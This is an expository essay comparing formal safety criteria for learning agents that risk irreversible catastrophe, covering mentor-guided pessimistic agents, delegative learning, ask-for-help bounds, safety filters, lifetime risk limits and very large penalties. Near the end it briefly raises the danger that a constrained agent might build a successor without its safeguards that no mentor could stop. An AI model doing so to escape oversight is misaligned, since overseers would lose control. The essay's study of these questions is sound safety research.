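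Part of this burden is easy to reduce. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could lead for the first $N$ steps, and the agent could then use its revised beliefs as its new prior. If that raises the weight of the true environment to 0.5, a $1-\beta$ of $5\times10^{-6}$ is enough. But the mentor's steps don't raise $c_E$, which depends on how complex the event is. If each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight and describing the event takes 40 extra bits, $c_E$ is about $10^{-12}$.

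If the weight of the truth never falls too far, the agent causes no event whose constant is at least some chosen size. This one condition covers all of these events, so their failure probabilities don't add together. However, these events include harmless and beneficial ones as well as disasters. The agent can't tell a fire from the first successful cure of a disease, and it leaves both to the mentor.

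### Safety from the first step, performance in the limit

Cohen and Hutter's results on reward are much weaker than their result on safety. They prove that, in the limit, the value of the agent's own policy at least matches the value of the mentor's, and the probability of calling the mentor goes to zero. They don't bound how long either takes. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds but know of none for performance in general environments.

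The agent can need the mentor for a long time, and extra caution makes that time longer. Suppose the agent also considers, for each $k$, an environment in which all rewards stop at step $k$, and gives it $1/k^2$ times the weight of the true one. When step $k$ arrives, the agent still assigns about $1/k$ of its belief to the environments that stop at $k$ or later, and the likeliest of them is the one that stops at $k$. As long as $1/k$ is above $1-\beta$, that environment is in the worst-case set, so every action has a worst-case value of 0 and the mentor has to act. Even if the agent has no other doubts, this happens at each of roughly the first 10,000 steps when $1-\beta=10^{-4}$, and each of roughly the first 100 million when $1-\beta=10^{-8}$.

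As in asymptotic optimality, the comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues therefore class this performance guarantee with those that don't count earlier errors. That matters less here than elsewhere because a separate theorem limits the errors. But an agent that accomplished nothing in its first million steps could still meet both the performance guarantee and the limit on errors.

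Cohen and Hutter found that an agent can remain distinguishable from its mentor however pessimistic it is. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. For any value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer who tests for bias eventually becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin isn't fair. If the mentor made every choice, there would be only a small chance of the observer ever becoming this sure.

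If the observer's test is simple enough for the theorem to apply, the agent in this example probably won't choose the toss that convinces the observer. But the exception for the mentor still lets the agent bring the count close to the threshold, and one of the mentor's ordinary tosses then crosses it. For a real hazard that builds up gradually, a mentor has to be safe in the situations the agent creates, which may be quite different from those the mentor would have reached alone.

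### Agents that leave only the exploration to a mentor

Mentee, an agent from the paper on asymptotic optimality by Cohen and colleagues, has a mentor but is not pessimistic. It explores by letting the mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. The probability of exploring goes to zero because, under its prior, the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. In the limit, the value of its policy is at least as high as the mentor's, provided the effective horizon is bounded.

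Both guarantees are asymptotic, and no theorem limits the harm Mentee does in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues say that only its exploration is safe, and that it may still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief. In their grid of traps, Mentee did better than its mentor, who knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. It called the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small grid and don't guarantee safety in other environments.

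Mentee treats the button as any Bayes-optimal agent would. If it assigns the bad environment a probability of 10 per cent, it presses the button the first time it acts for itself. Watching the mentor doesn't change this, because Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment. After seeing the mentor refuse to press a thousand times, Mentee learns that the mentor doesn't press, but it doesn't infer that the mentor might have a reason.

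The agent in Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning makes that inference. Each of its hypotheses describes both an environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a long-run optimal action with more than some minimum probability $\epsilon$. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen very low. It follows the best policy for a hypothesis drawn from its beliefs, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

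Suppose the advisor presses the button with probability 10 per cent per step in the good environment and never presses it in the bad one. The agent starts out believing the two environments are equally likely, and it delegates to the advisor whenever it wants to press. After the advisor has declined 44 times, the agent assigns the good environment a probability of about 1 per cent, so it has learned that the button is probably dangerous without pressing it.

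Kosoy proves that regret relative to the optimal policy, not just to the advisor, goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A trap reduces value by a fixed amount however patient the agent is, so the probability of entering one must also go to zero. The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound shrinks slowly, in proportion to $N^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, and ignoring all other factors, the bound falls to 0.01 only when $1-\gamma$ is about $10^{-14}$.

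### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues drop Bayesian beliefs altogether in their 2024 paper and write the goal of survival directly into the objective. At each step the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is again the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. (Here $\mu$ stands for payoffs, not for an environment.) With $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, regret is the difference between two chances of surviving the whole run:

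$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

They require the expected regret to be subconstant, so the total has to go to zero as the planned length $T$ of the run grows. A sublinear total is not enough. In the earlier example of a 1 per cent risk at each of 10,000 steps, the risks add up to 100 expected failures. That is the square root of $T$ and would count as very good under an ordinary regret bound, but the agent has practically no chance of surviving. If the risk per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, longer runs only make this worse:

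| Length of run | Risk at each step | Sum of the risks | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | about $2\times10^{-44}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about $3\times10^{-435}$ |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 99 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9 per cent |

The accumulated risk can only grow within any one run, but a run planned to be longer can carry a smaller total risk. This is because the agent is given $T$ in advance, and when $T$ is larger it sets a stricter standard for what counts as familiar and asks for help more often in total. The guarantee therefore covers only a run of the planned length, and doesn't apply if an agent set up for a thousand steps is left running for a million.

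Help alone doesn't make this possible. The paper's Theorem 4.1 shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in another. If the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the risks from wrong guesses add up to about 11, and the agent's chance of survival is about 0.001 per cent.

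The number of sections matters because the danger of a wrong action can't change too abruptly from one point to the next. With a million sections, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would survive more than half the time. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about all of them. The proof needs a number in between, and one always exists when the number of questions grows more slowly than the length of the run.

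### When asking for help is enough

The positive result adds two assumptions. The first is local generalization: what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar risks, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a similarity measure based only on size would fail, though a richer description of the two cases might still separate them. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or build such a description itself, but it must be given some indication of how far the current situation is from the ones it has asked about.

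The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. A driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance follows a policy from a very simple class. But an adversary who chose every situation could keep placing the obstacle halfway between the farthest distance at which the driver is known to brake and the nearest at which the driver is known not to. The theorem covers classes like this one only if the situations have some spread, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly.

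The algorithm has a part for each assumption. One part uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, which limits the number of wrong predictions. The other makes the agent ask for help if the nearest situation in which the mentor demonstrated the predicted action is too far from the current one. This limits how dangerous any remaining mistake can be.

For situations described by $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $n=1$ and a million steps, the agent asks about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake carries a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000, so the total is about 0.01.

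The rates get much worse when it takes more numbers to describe a situation. With $n=10$, the same formulas give a regret of about 0.5 after a million steps, with questions on about 72 per cent of those steps. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take $10^{42}$ steps. A camera image has far more than ten numbers, although fewer might be enough to describe what matters for safety.

### Reward as well as survival

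An agent whose only objective is survival may have no reason to do anything useful. The 2024 paper therefore ends with the open question of whether an agent can also earn high reward in a single run with irreversible mistakes, while asking for help on a vanishing share of steps. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues answer yes, under similar assumptions.

In the result mentioned earlier, regret compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's, so it includes reward lost to traps. The regret and the number of questions the agent asks both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is sublinear.

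The proof shows why the stricter survival condition matters even for reward. After a single wrong step, the agent may never return to the mentor's path, and it can then lose up to 1 on every remaining step. If the total risk from such steps is 0.03, the expected loss can be about $0.03\,T$. In general, the regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the summed regret in survival chances. The regret in reward is therefore sublinear if this sum shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, but the bound is useless if the sum grows, even slowly.

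The agent never sees the survival chances, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound holds for every assignment of those chances that satisfies local generalization. As with the pessimistic agent, the designer doesn't have to specify which transitions are catastrophic.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, comparable to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. It also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, and one of its steps takes a lot of computation. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

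Plaut and colleagues' agent may never do better than its mentor, so they guarantee only mediocre results when the mentor is mediocre. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, who only has to avoid traps and sometimes choose well. However, Plaut and colleagues don't need to assume a finite list of hypotheses or a world in which the same few states keep coming back.

### Safety filters

A safety filter gives a stronger guarantee than any of these mentors. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues consider a Markov decision process with some states marked as failures. They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero, both during and after learning.

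The filter works with the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever chance brings. A car at high speed just in front of a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it is already outside this set. A perfect filter lets through every action that is certain to keep the agent inside the set and replaces every other action with one that is. If the agent starts inside, Oh and colleagues prove three things:

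1. The agent stays inside throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary discounted decision processes also converges with the filter in place.
3. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one under the filter, if it keeps the filter when deployed, is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

The third claim holds because a perfect filter allows every safe action and so removes no safe policy, although engineers often suspect that filters hold learning back. An unsafe action proposed by the agent has the same effect as some safe action, so the agent gains nothing by proposing it. From the agent's side, the filter is part of an environment with no failures. The guarantee is again mixed, since the agent is safe from the first step but is guaranteed to perform well only once the learning algorithm has converged.

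Oh and colleagues tested the idea by applying two filters to a simulated car in two tasks. The first filter used a neural network to judge whether the current state was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop. With the second filter, there were no violations in five runs of each task, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of two unfiltered methods. With the first, there were some violations, but fewer than without a filter.

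Both filters relied on networks trained in the same way, but the successful one also had a simulator and a known safe state, a stationary car. Stopping isn't safe for an aircraft in flight or a patient in surgery. Exact methods for computing the safe set don't scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and this benchmark has more than 40.

If a filter blocks too much, the agent may still be safe but can miss the best policy, whereas the safety claim fails if the filter blocks too little. Even a small rate of missed unsafe actions may still matter, because Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing them. If the policy proposes 10,000 unsafe actions and the filter misses one in a thousand, the expected number of failures is ten.

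Requiring certainty is also a limitation. If every action carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the agent can't be certain of avoiding failure forever from any state, so the safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Has the danger only moved?

An obvious objection is that these results don't remove the danger but move it to the mentor or the filter. The assumptions give the objection some force:

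| Result | What the helper must do | Risk over the whole run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter, pessimistic agent | Never cause the catastrophe when asked to act | At most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ | At least the mentor's, in the limit |
| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | Explore safely | No bound | At least the mentor's, in the limit |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 | Approaches the optimum as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
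| Plaut and colleagues, follow-up | Act in a way that carries over to similar situations | The mentor's own risk, plus a term that vanishes for long runs | Average approaches at least the mentor's |
| Oh and colleagues | Block every unsafe action and no safe one | Zero | Approaches that of the best safe policy |

The objection is mostly right about the filter. In the button example, a perfect filter has to allow the press in the good environment and block it in the bad one, so it already contains the one fact the agent lacks. The theorem is still useful because it shows that safety knowledge needn't reduce long-run performance, but it doesn't show where that knowledge comes from.

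A mentor who acts in the agent's place only has to behave well. A surgeon, for example, can operate safely without being able to list every fatal mistake or judge every strange plan that a machine might propose. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that a supervisor who watches and intervenes may not recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though he would never carry it out himself. The theorems use the mentor's good behaviour to limit what the agent does alone. Relying on behaviour helps because much of what people know about danger is partly intuitive and hard to write down.

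The agent's guarantee still depends on how safe the mentor is. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor would survive with a probability of about 37 per cent. An agent with a regret of 0.01 is then guaranteed a survival probability of at least about 36 per cent, which is too low to be useful. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if an application has no nearly safe mentor, it may be better not to build it.

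The number of questions the agent asks also matters. In the follow-up, the formula gives about 530,000 questions for $n=10$ and a million steps. A person answering one a minute, eight hours a day, would need about three years without a day off. Tired people make mistakes, but these theorems all assume that the mentor's reliability doesn't depend on how often the agent asks.

A mentor's help is least useful against dangers that nobody understands. Suppose the mentor knows no more than the agent about what the button does. If the mentor cautiously keeps working, the agent of Plaut and colleagues copies this, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps working too. Neither is harmed, but both forgo half the attainable reward if the environment is the good one. If the mentor gambles and presses the button, everyone is ruined in the bad environment. Both guarantees still hold, because the pessimistic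 agent didn't cause the event and the other agent did no worse than its mentor.

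## Which criterion fits a single irreversible catastrophe

The fear behind all these criteria is that a learning agent will do one thing, once, that nobody can undo. A criterion that answers this fear has to meet six requirements:

1. Every step counts, including the steps of the learning period.
2. There is no averaging over time, so good behaviour at other steps can't offset the catastrophe.
3. There is no rebasing after ruin. The comparison is with what the agent could have had, not with the best that is left.
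4. The claim holds in the true environment, and not just on average over the agent's beliefs.
5. Some agent can meet it.
6. It doesn't reward uselessness, so an agent can't satisfy it merely by achieving nothing.

| Criterion | Every step counts | No averaging over time | No rebasing | True environment | Can be met | No reward for uselessness | Verdict on the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
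| Asymptotic optimality | No | Yes, except the weak form | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must press eventually |
| Sublinear regret from the start | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only without traps or with help | Yes | No policy satisfies it |
| PAC mistake count, unbroken run | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must press by a deadline, with high probability |
| Bayes-optimality | Late steps barely | No | Yes | No | In principle | Depends on the prior | Press at once if ruin is less likely than not, otherwise never |
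| Discounted expected-cost limit | Late steps barely | No | Yes | Yes | With a safe routine | No | May work for a while and then press with certainty |
| Lifetime limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a safe routine | No | May press with probability at most $\delta$ |
| Lifetime limit plus performance close to a mentor's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With a safe mentor | Yes, if the mentor is useful | Works as long as a cautious mentor does |

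Some of these scores are debatable. A PAC bound does count the step into ruin, but only as one of the many mistakes it permits. Bayes-optimality adds up rewards over time, so a long period of high reward can outweigh ruin at the end. In the last row, the scores for the first three requirements describe the limit on catastrophe, since the criterion's performance half may ignore early steps or average over them. The scores in the true-environment column depend on the theorem's class of environments including the real one.

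### The case for two criteria

The argument for combining a lifetime limit with a separate performance criterion has six premises.

1. The catastrophe can happen only once and nothing repairs it, so what matters is whether it ever happens. The quantity to control is therefore its probability over the whole run, learning included.
2. The harm would happen in the actual environment, so the limit has to hold there, whatever the agent believes.
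3. No physical machine can guarantee a probability of exactly zero, so the limit has to be some small positive $\delta$.
4. A limit alone is not enough, because an idle agent may satisfy it. Plaut and colleagues note that avoiding catastrophe in a particular environment generally doesn't suffice for high reward there.
5. The performance criterion can't demand near-optimal behaviour in every environment. In the button example, that would force the agent to press with high probability. The agent's performance should instead be compared with that of a policy that respects the limit, such as a safe mentor's.
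6. An agent can satisfy both criteria, as the theorems about mentors and safety filters show.

The sixth premise is the weakest because those theorems assume a very reliable helper and often an impractical amount of computation. The first premise also excludes many serious harms because they come in degrees or happen repeatedly, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

### Severity and the sharp line

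A 1 per cent limit on the probability of catastrophe applies equally whether the catastrophe would kill one person or a million. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to an attack with biological weapons. If one limit covers all of these, an agent could stay within it while running a 1 per cent risk of the worst.

A designer can set a separate limit on the probability of each class of harm, perhaps 1 in 100 for wrecking the robot and one in a million for killing someone. This works well when the classes differ in kind, as human extinction does from a disaster that some people survive. It works less well for harms that vary by degree, such as floods. If a flood that destroys 1,000 houses is a catastrophe and one that destroys 999 isn't, a single house determines which limit applies. Making the boundary vague doesn't help much. If one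 more house never turns an acceptable flood into a catastrophe, a long series of small trades that each seem justified can end with the whole town flooded.

The line at $\delta$ is just as abrupt. Moral philosophers have a similar problem with absolute prohibitions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows for sure whether he is acting on purpose. The question is how certain the rescuer must be that he is before shooting him.

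Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers to the general question. If any chance of a forbidden act rules an action out, almost everything is forbidden, because almost any action might break some forgotten promise. If only certainty rules it out, the prohibition practically never applies. Huemer also rejects a threshold in between, because risks below the threshold can add up to one above it.

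A designer can set a risk threshold of 1 per cent so that somebody can check whether the agent stays below it. The designer needn't believe that a risk of 1.01 per cent is much worse than one of 0.99 per cent. If the performance criterion also counts the catastrophe as a loss, the agent has a reason not to take a 0.99 per cent risk for a trivial gain. The choice of threshold then matters less, though it is still arbitrary.

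### Risks that add up

Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and two projects each carry an independent risk of 0.6 per cent. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if A is permissible whether or not one does B, and B is permissible whether or not one does A, then doing both is permissible.

A lifetime limit avoids this version of the objection because it applies to the whole policy. It can allow A on its own, but not in a plan that also includes B.

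However, this means the agent has to remember risks that came to nothing. Suppose it completes the first project without an accident. The second project carries a 0.6 per cent risk, which would be acceptable to an agent starting today. This agent still has to give it up, which may seem irrational because the first danger has passed. But if it renewed its allowance after every success, it would limit the risk of each project without bounding its lifetime risk.

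Huemer's example from criminal justice shows the same problem on a larger scale. If courts convict 1,000 defendants and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that all of them are guilty is less than one in 20,000. It seems that anyone who thinks knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong would have to support abolishing the courts.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that moral constraints protect individual people. Each defendant has a claim against being punished on weak evidence, and the group as a whole has no separate claim. This is reasonable for trials, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would strike everybody, because every additional risk then falls on the same people.

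This matters when there are many agents. If 1,000 independent agents each have a 0.1 per cent lifetime risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\text{ per cent}.$$

Every designer can truthfully report that their own agent is within its limit. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, each agent's limit would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Someone would have to know how many agents there are and be able to set their limits. If the number of agents keeps growing, later agents need ever smaller limits, just as later steps do when a single agent runs for an unknown time.

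The 63 per cent figure assumes that the agents fail independently, which may be unrealistic. If all 1,000 agents are copies of one program and would fail in exactly the same situations, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 0.1 per cent. The sum of the individual risks, here 100 per cent, is an upper bound however the failures are related.

Expected utility doesn't solve this problem either, because it gives an agent less reason to be careful when others are more reckless. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent is considering an action with a 0.1 per cent risk of ending the world, and knows that 999 others are taking the same risk. The others have about a 63 per cent chance of ending the world anyway, so this agent's risk makes a difference only in the remaining 37 per cent of cases.

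### Continuity

Expected utility theory assumes continuity, an axiom about preferences. Continuity implies that if heaven is better than ordinary work and ordinary work is better than ruin, then a gamble between heaven and ruin is better than ordinary work when the chance of ruin is small enough.

A strict priority for safety violates this axiom. The agent always chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses reward only to break ties, so it never accepts even a tiny increase in that probability for any gain in reward. It would give up all its reward to reduce a risk from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. Since exact ties are rare, reward would hardly ever affect its choices.

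A limit of $\delta$ is less extreme because the agent may trade risk for reward below it, but it still violates continuity at the limit. Suppose $\delta$ is 1 per cent and the agent prefers a gamble with exactly that risk of ruin to working. Mixing in any chance of certain ruin, even one in a billion, makes the gamble unacceptable.

The limit also violates the axiom of independence, under which an unrelated possibility shouldn't reverse a preference. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and an agent prefers a project with a 0.8 per cent risk to riskless work. A coin toss decides whether it gets to make this choice or has to carry out another project with a 1.5 per cent risk. If it plans to choose the 0.8 per cent project, its total risk is 1.15 per cent. If it plans to choose work, the total is 0.75 per cent. The agent therefore has to plan on work, although the coin toss doesn't change either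 option.

These are serious objections to the limit as a theory of what is valuable. They matter less when designers write the limit into a specification because they can't state the probabilities and losses precisely. An expected-utility calculation may then rest on invented numbers, and a cruder rule may do better in practice. But the cruder rule will probably lead to some strange choices close to the limit.

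### When information seems harmful

One of those strange choices is to refuse free information. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example with a chance constraint in which information has negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than partial information.

For example, a factory has a 1 per cent chance of flooding this year, and a barrier that would prevent the flood costs 100. The manager wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the chance of a flood, given what she knows, at or below 1 per cent. With no forecast, she doesn't build the barrier and spends nothing.

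Suppose she now gets a perfect forecast for free. In one year out of a hundred it predicts a flood, and she has to build the barrier. Her average spending rises from 0 to 1, so by her own accounts the forecast is worth −1 and she should pay to avoid it. A weaker forecast that predicts half of all floods and gives no false alarms is worth −0.5. Without an alarm, the remaining risk is about 0.5 per cent, so she builds nothing.

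Her accounts leave out the flood. The perfect forecast prevents every flood, but she gets no credit for this because the risk was already within the limit.

One reply is to apply the limit to her plan as a whole, before the forecast arrives. She may then ignore the forecast and still have a 1 per cent risk, so receiving it can't make her worse off. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) draws the same distinction for cautious agents that judge each action by the worst of several probability estimates. Information can't hurt such an agent if the agent is free to ignore it, but it can have negative value if the agent has to act on it.

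Under this reply, though, a manager who cares only about spending would do nothing even after reading that a flood is certain this year, because her plan had a risk of only 1 per cent when she made it. A lifetime limit has the same problem. It bounds the chance of disaster as calculated at the start, so an agent may satisfy it while knowingly letting the rare disaster that its plan allowed for happen.

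The better reply is to include the catastrophe in the performance criterion as well. If the flood costs a million, the manager without a forecast builds the barrier every year, at a cost of 100. With a perfect forecast, she builds it only when necessary, at an average cost of 1 a year, so the forecast is worth 99 a year. She doesn't need a precise estimate of the damage, since any figure above 10,000 gives the same result.

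The original debate included something similar. In 1985, Jagannathan proposed restating such problems with a utility function, so that information never has negative value. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* that the new problem isn't equivalent to the old one, so this result doesn't refute Blau's example. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau used a numerical example to show that the value of information is still difficult to explain within the original framework.

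LaValle's point is correct, and it applies to the manager too. She has changed her problem, but she had good reason to, because the old one omitted something she cared about.

*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* makes a broader criticism of chance constraints. It compares them with models of "recourse", in which the decision-maker can correct a bad outcome later at some penalty, and concludes that chance constraints are seriously deficient as a modelling method. This is persuasive where repair is possible, because a penalty for repair gives more information than a limit on the probability of a bad outcome, but less so for a catastrophe that nobody can repair.

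Information can also be especially valuable under a lifetime limit. With $\delta=0.01$, the limit capped the agent's value in the good button environment at 0.505. If the agent can read the manual first, it can achieve 0.99 at $\gamma=0.99$ without any risk in the bad environment.

### Catastrophes already on their way

In the button example, ordinary work is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that a hidden hazard has a 1 in 500 chance of causing ruin at each step until somebody removes it. An agent that works for 1,000 steps without removing the hazard has about an 86 per cent chance of ruin, even though its work does nothing to cause that ruin.

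A lifetime limit on catastrophes works poorly here. The passive agent satisfies the limit if it covers only catastrophes that the agent causes, and there may be no policy that satisfies it if it covers every catastrophe. Comparing the agent with the mentor doesn't help if the mentor can't remove the hazard either.

Kosoy studies this problem in a variant of delegative reinforcement learning. The original version assumed that the advisor never takes an action that loses long-term value. With a latent catastrophe, every delay loses some long-term value because the catastrophe may happen in the meantime. An advisor who met this assumption would already be taking the best possible countermeasures, so the agent couldn't improve on them.

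The variant divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. The advisor has to meet the old standard in safe states. In dangerous states, it may let value "leak" at a small rate per step, but must take the right countermeasure with some minimum probability when the opportunity arises.

Kosoy's example works like a combination lock. To avert the catastrophe, somebody has to enter the right code of $n$ binary digits and confirm it. Until then, the catastrophe strikes with probability $n^{-5}$ at each step. Confirming a wrong code is fatal. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random, but confirms a complete code with a fixed probability if it is right and with probability only $n^{-5}$ if it is wrong.

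For $n=40$, the risk per step is about one in 100 million. The advisor alone would need about a trillion steps to find the right code, so the catastrophe would almost certainly happen first. A policy that knew the code would finish in about 41 steps, with a total risk of about 4 in 10 million. The learning agent starts with a fixed list of candidate codes. It can enter one and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it, which combines the agent's ability to find plans with the advisor's ability to recognize a good one.

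Kosoy proves that as $n$ grows, the agent's probability of catastrophe goes to zero while the advisor's goes to 1, so the agent can be much safer than its advisor. But the bound on the agent's probability shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, it is about 40 per cent for a 40-digit code and reaches 1 per cent only at 100 million digits. The result also depends on the short list, because an agent that had to consider every possible code would have the same problem as the advisor.

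The best reply to the objection is therefore to change the benchmark. When a catastrophe is already latent, the agent's chance of avoiding it should be close to the best attainable chance, rather than meet a fixed $\delta$. This more permissive criterion is also dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes a disaster is coming can justify a drastic action that a fixed limit would have ruled out.

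### Would a large enough loss do the same work?

A Bayesian can answer most of these objections by replacing the limit with a very large loss. The size of the harm then matters, there is no sharp line, and the continuity axiom holds. Free information never has negative value to an agent that may ignore it, and the agent acts against a latent danger whenever waiting looks worse. The agent can also be very cautious, since a loss of about 500,000 per step was enough to make it refuse a one-in-a-million risk from the button.

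*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this idea to design an agent with proven guarantees. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the highest value it expects to achieve falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also act at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

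The prior is like AIXI's, so, as with the pessimistic agent, it always includes environments in which some event that hasn't happened yet would be disastrous, here by bringing a reward of $-L$ forever. If the agent gives these environments a total probability of $P$ once the event has happened, its expected value from then on is at most

$$(1-P)\cdot 1+P\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)P.$$

This is −1 or less when $L+1\ge 2/P$. For an event $E$ that a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognize, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the agent's own policy will never be the first to take an action that completes $E$. Pressing the button is a very simple event of this kind, so with a large enough $L$ the agent leaves the first press to a mentor in both the good and the bad environment.

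This result is strong because it involves no $\delta$ and the required $L$ doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. But the agent needs the override and safe mentors as well as the loss. $L$ also has to double for every extra bit in the description of the event. If the description takes 40 bits, $L$ has to be about a trillion times $2^C$.

A loss that large may make the agent depend on its mentors for a very long time. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps at which the override hands control to a mentor by

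$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $w_\mu=2^{-100}$, this is about 7 million steps for $L=1{,}000$ and about 8 quadrillion for $L=2^{40}$. The real number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

Like the pessimistic agent, this one can't tell good novelty from bad, so a large $L$ may keep it from outcomes that its mentors can't achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also mention the danger that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

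The main reply to the Bayesian is that both the prior and the loss have to be right. Without the override, a designer who relies on expected value has to assign a suitable loss to every disaster the agent could cause, including those nobody has thought of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under those conditions, specifying a safe objective would take an impractically large amount of information.

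Setting the loss extremely high as a precaution can also let tiny probabilities of disaster dominate every decision, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses. With a loss of a trillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster counts about as much as everything else the agent could gain, and nobody can estimate such chances reliably.

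The choice depends mostly on which inputs the designer can trust. An insurer with a century of flood records may trust a prior. For an event that has never happened, a mentor's common sense is probably more reliable than any estimate of the event's probability, which favours a lifetime limit.

### Choosing by circumstances

A lifetime limit with a separate performance criterion is best when the feared event is clear-cut and irreparable, the agent has a safe routine or mentor, and waiting is reasonably safe. If waiting is dangerous, the agent should aim for the best attainable chance of survival. If the agent has no mentor but has good evidence about the probabilities, Bayes-optimality is better, because it weighs the danger of acting against the danger of doing nothing.

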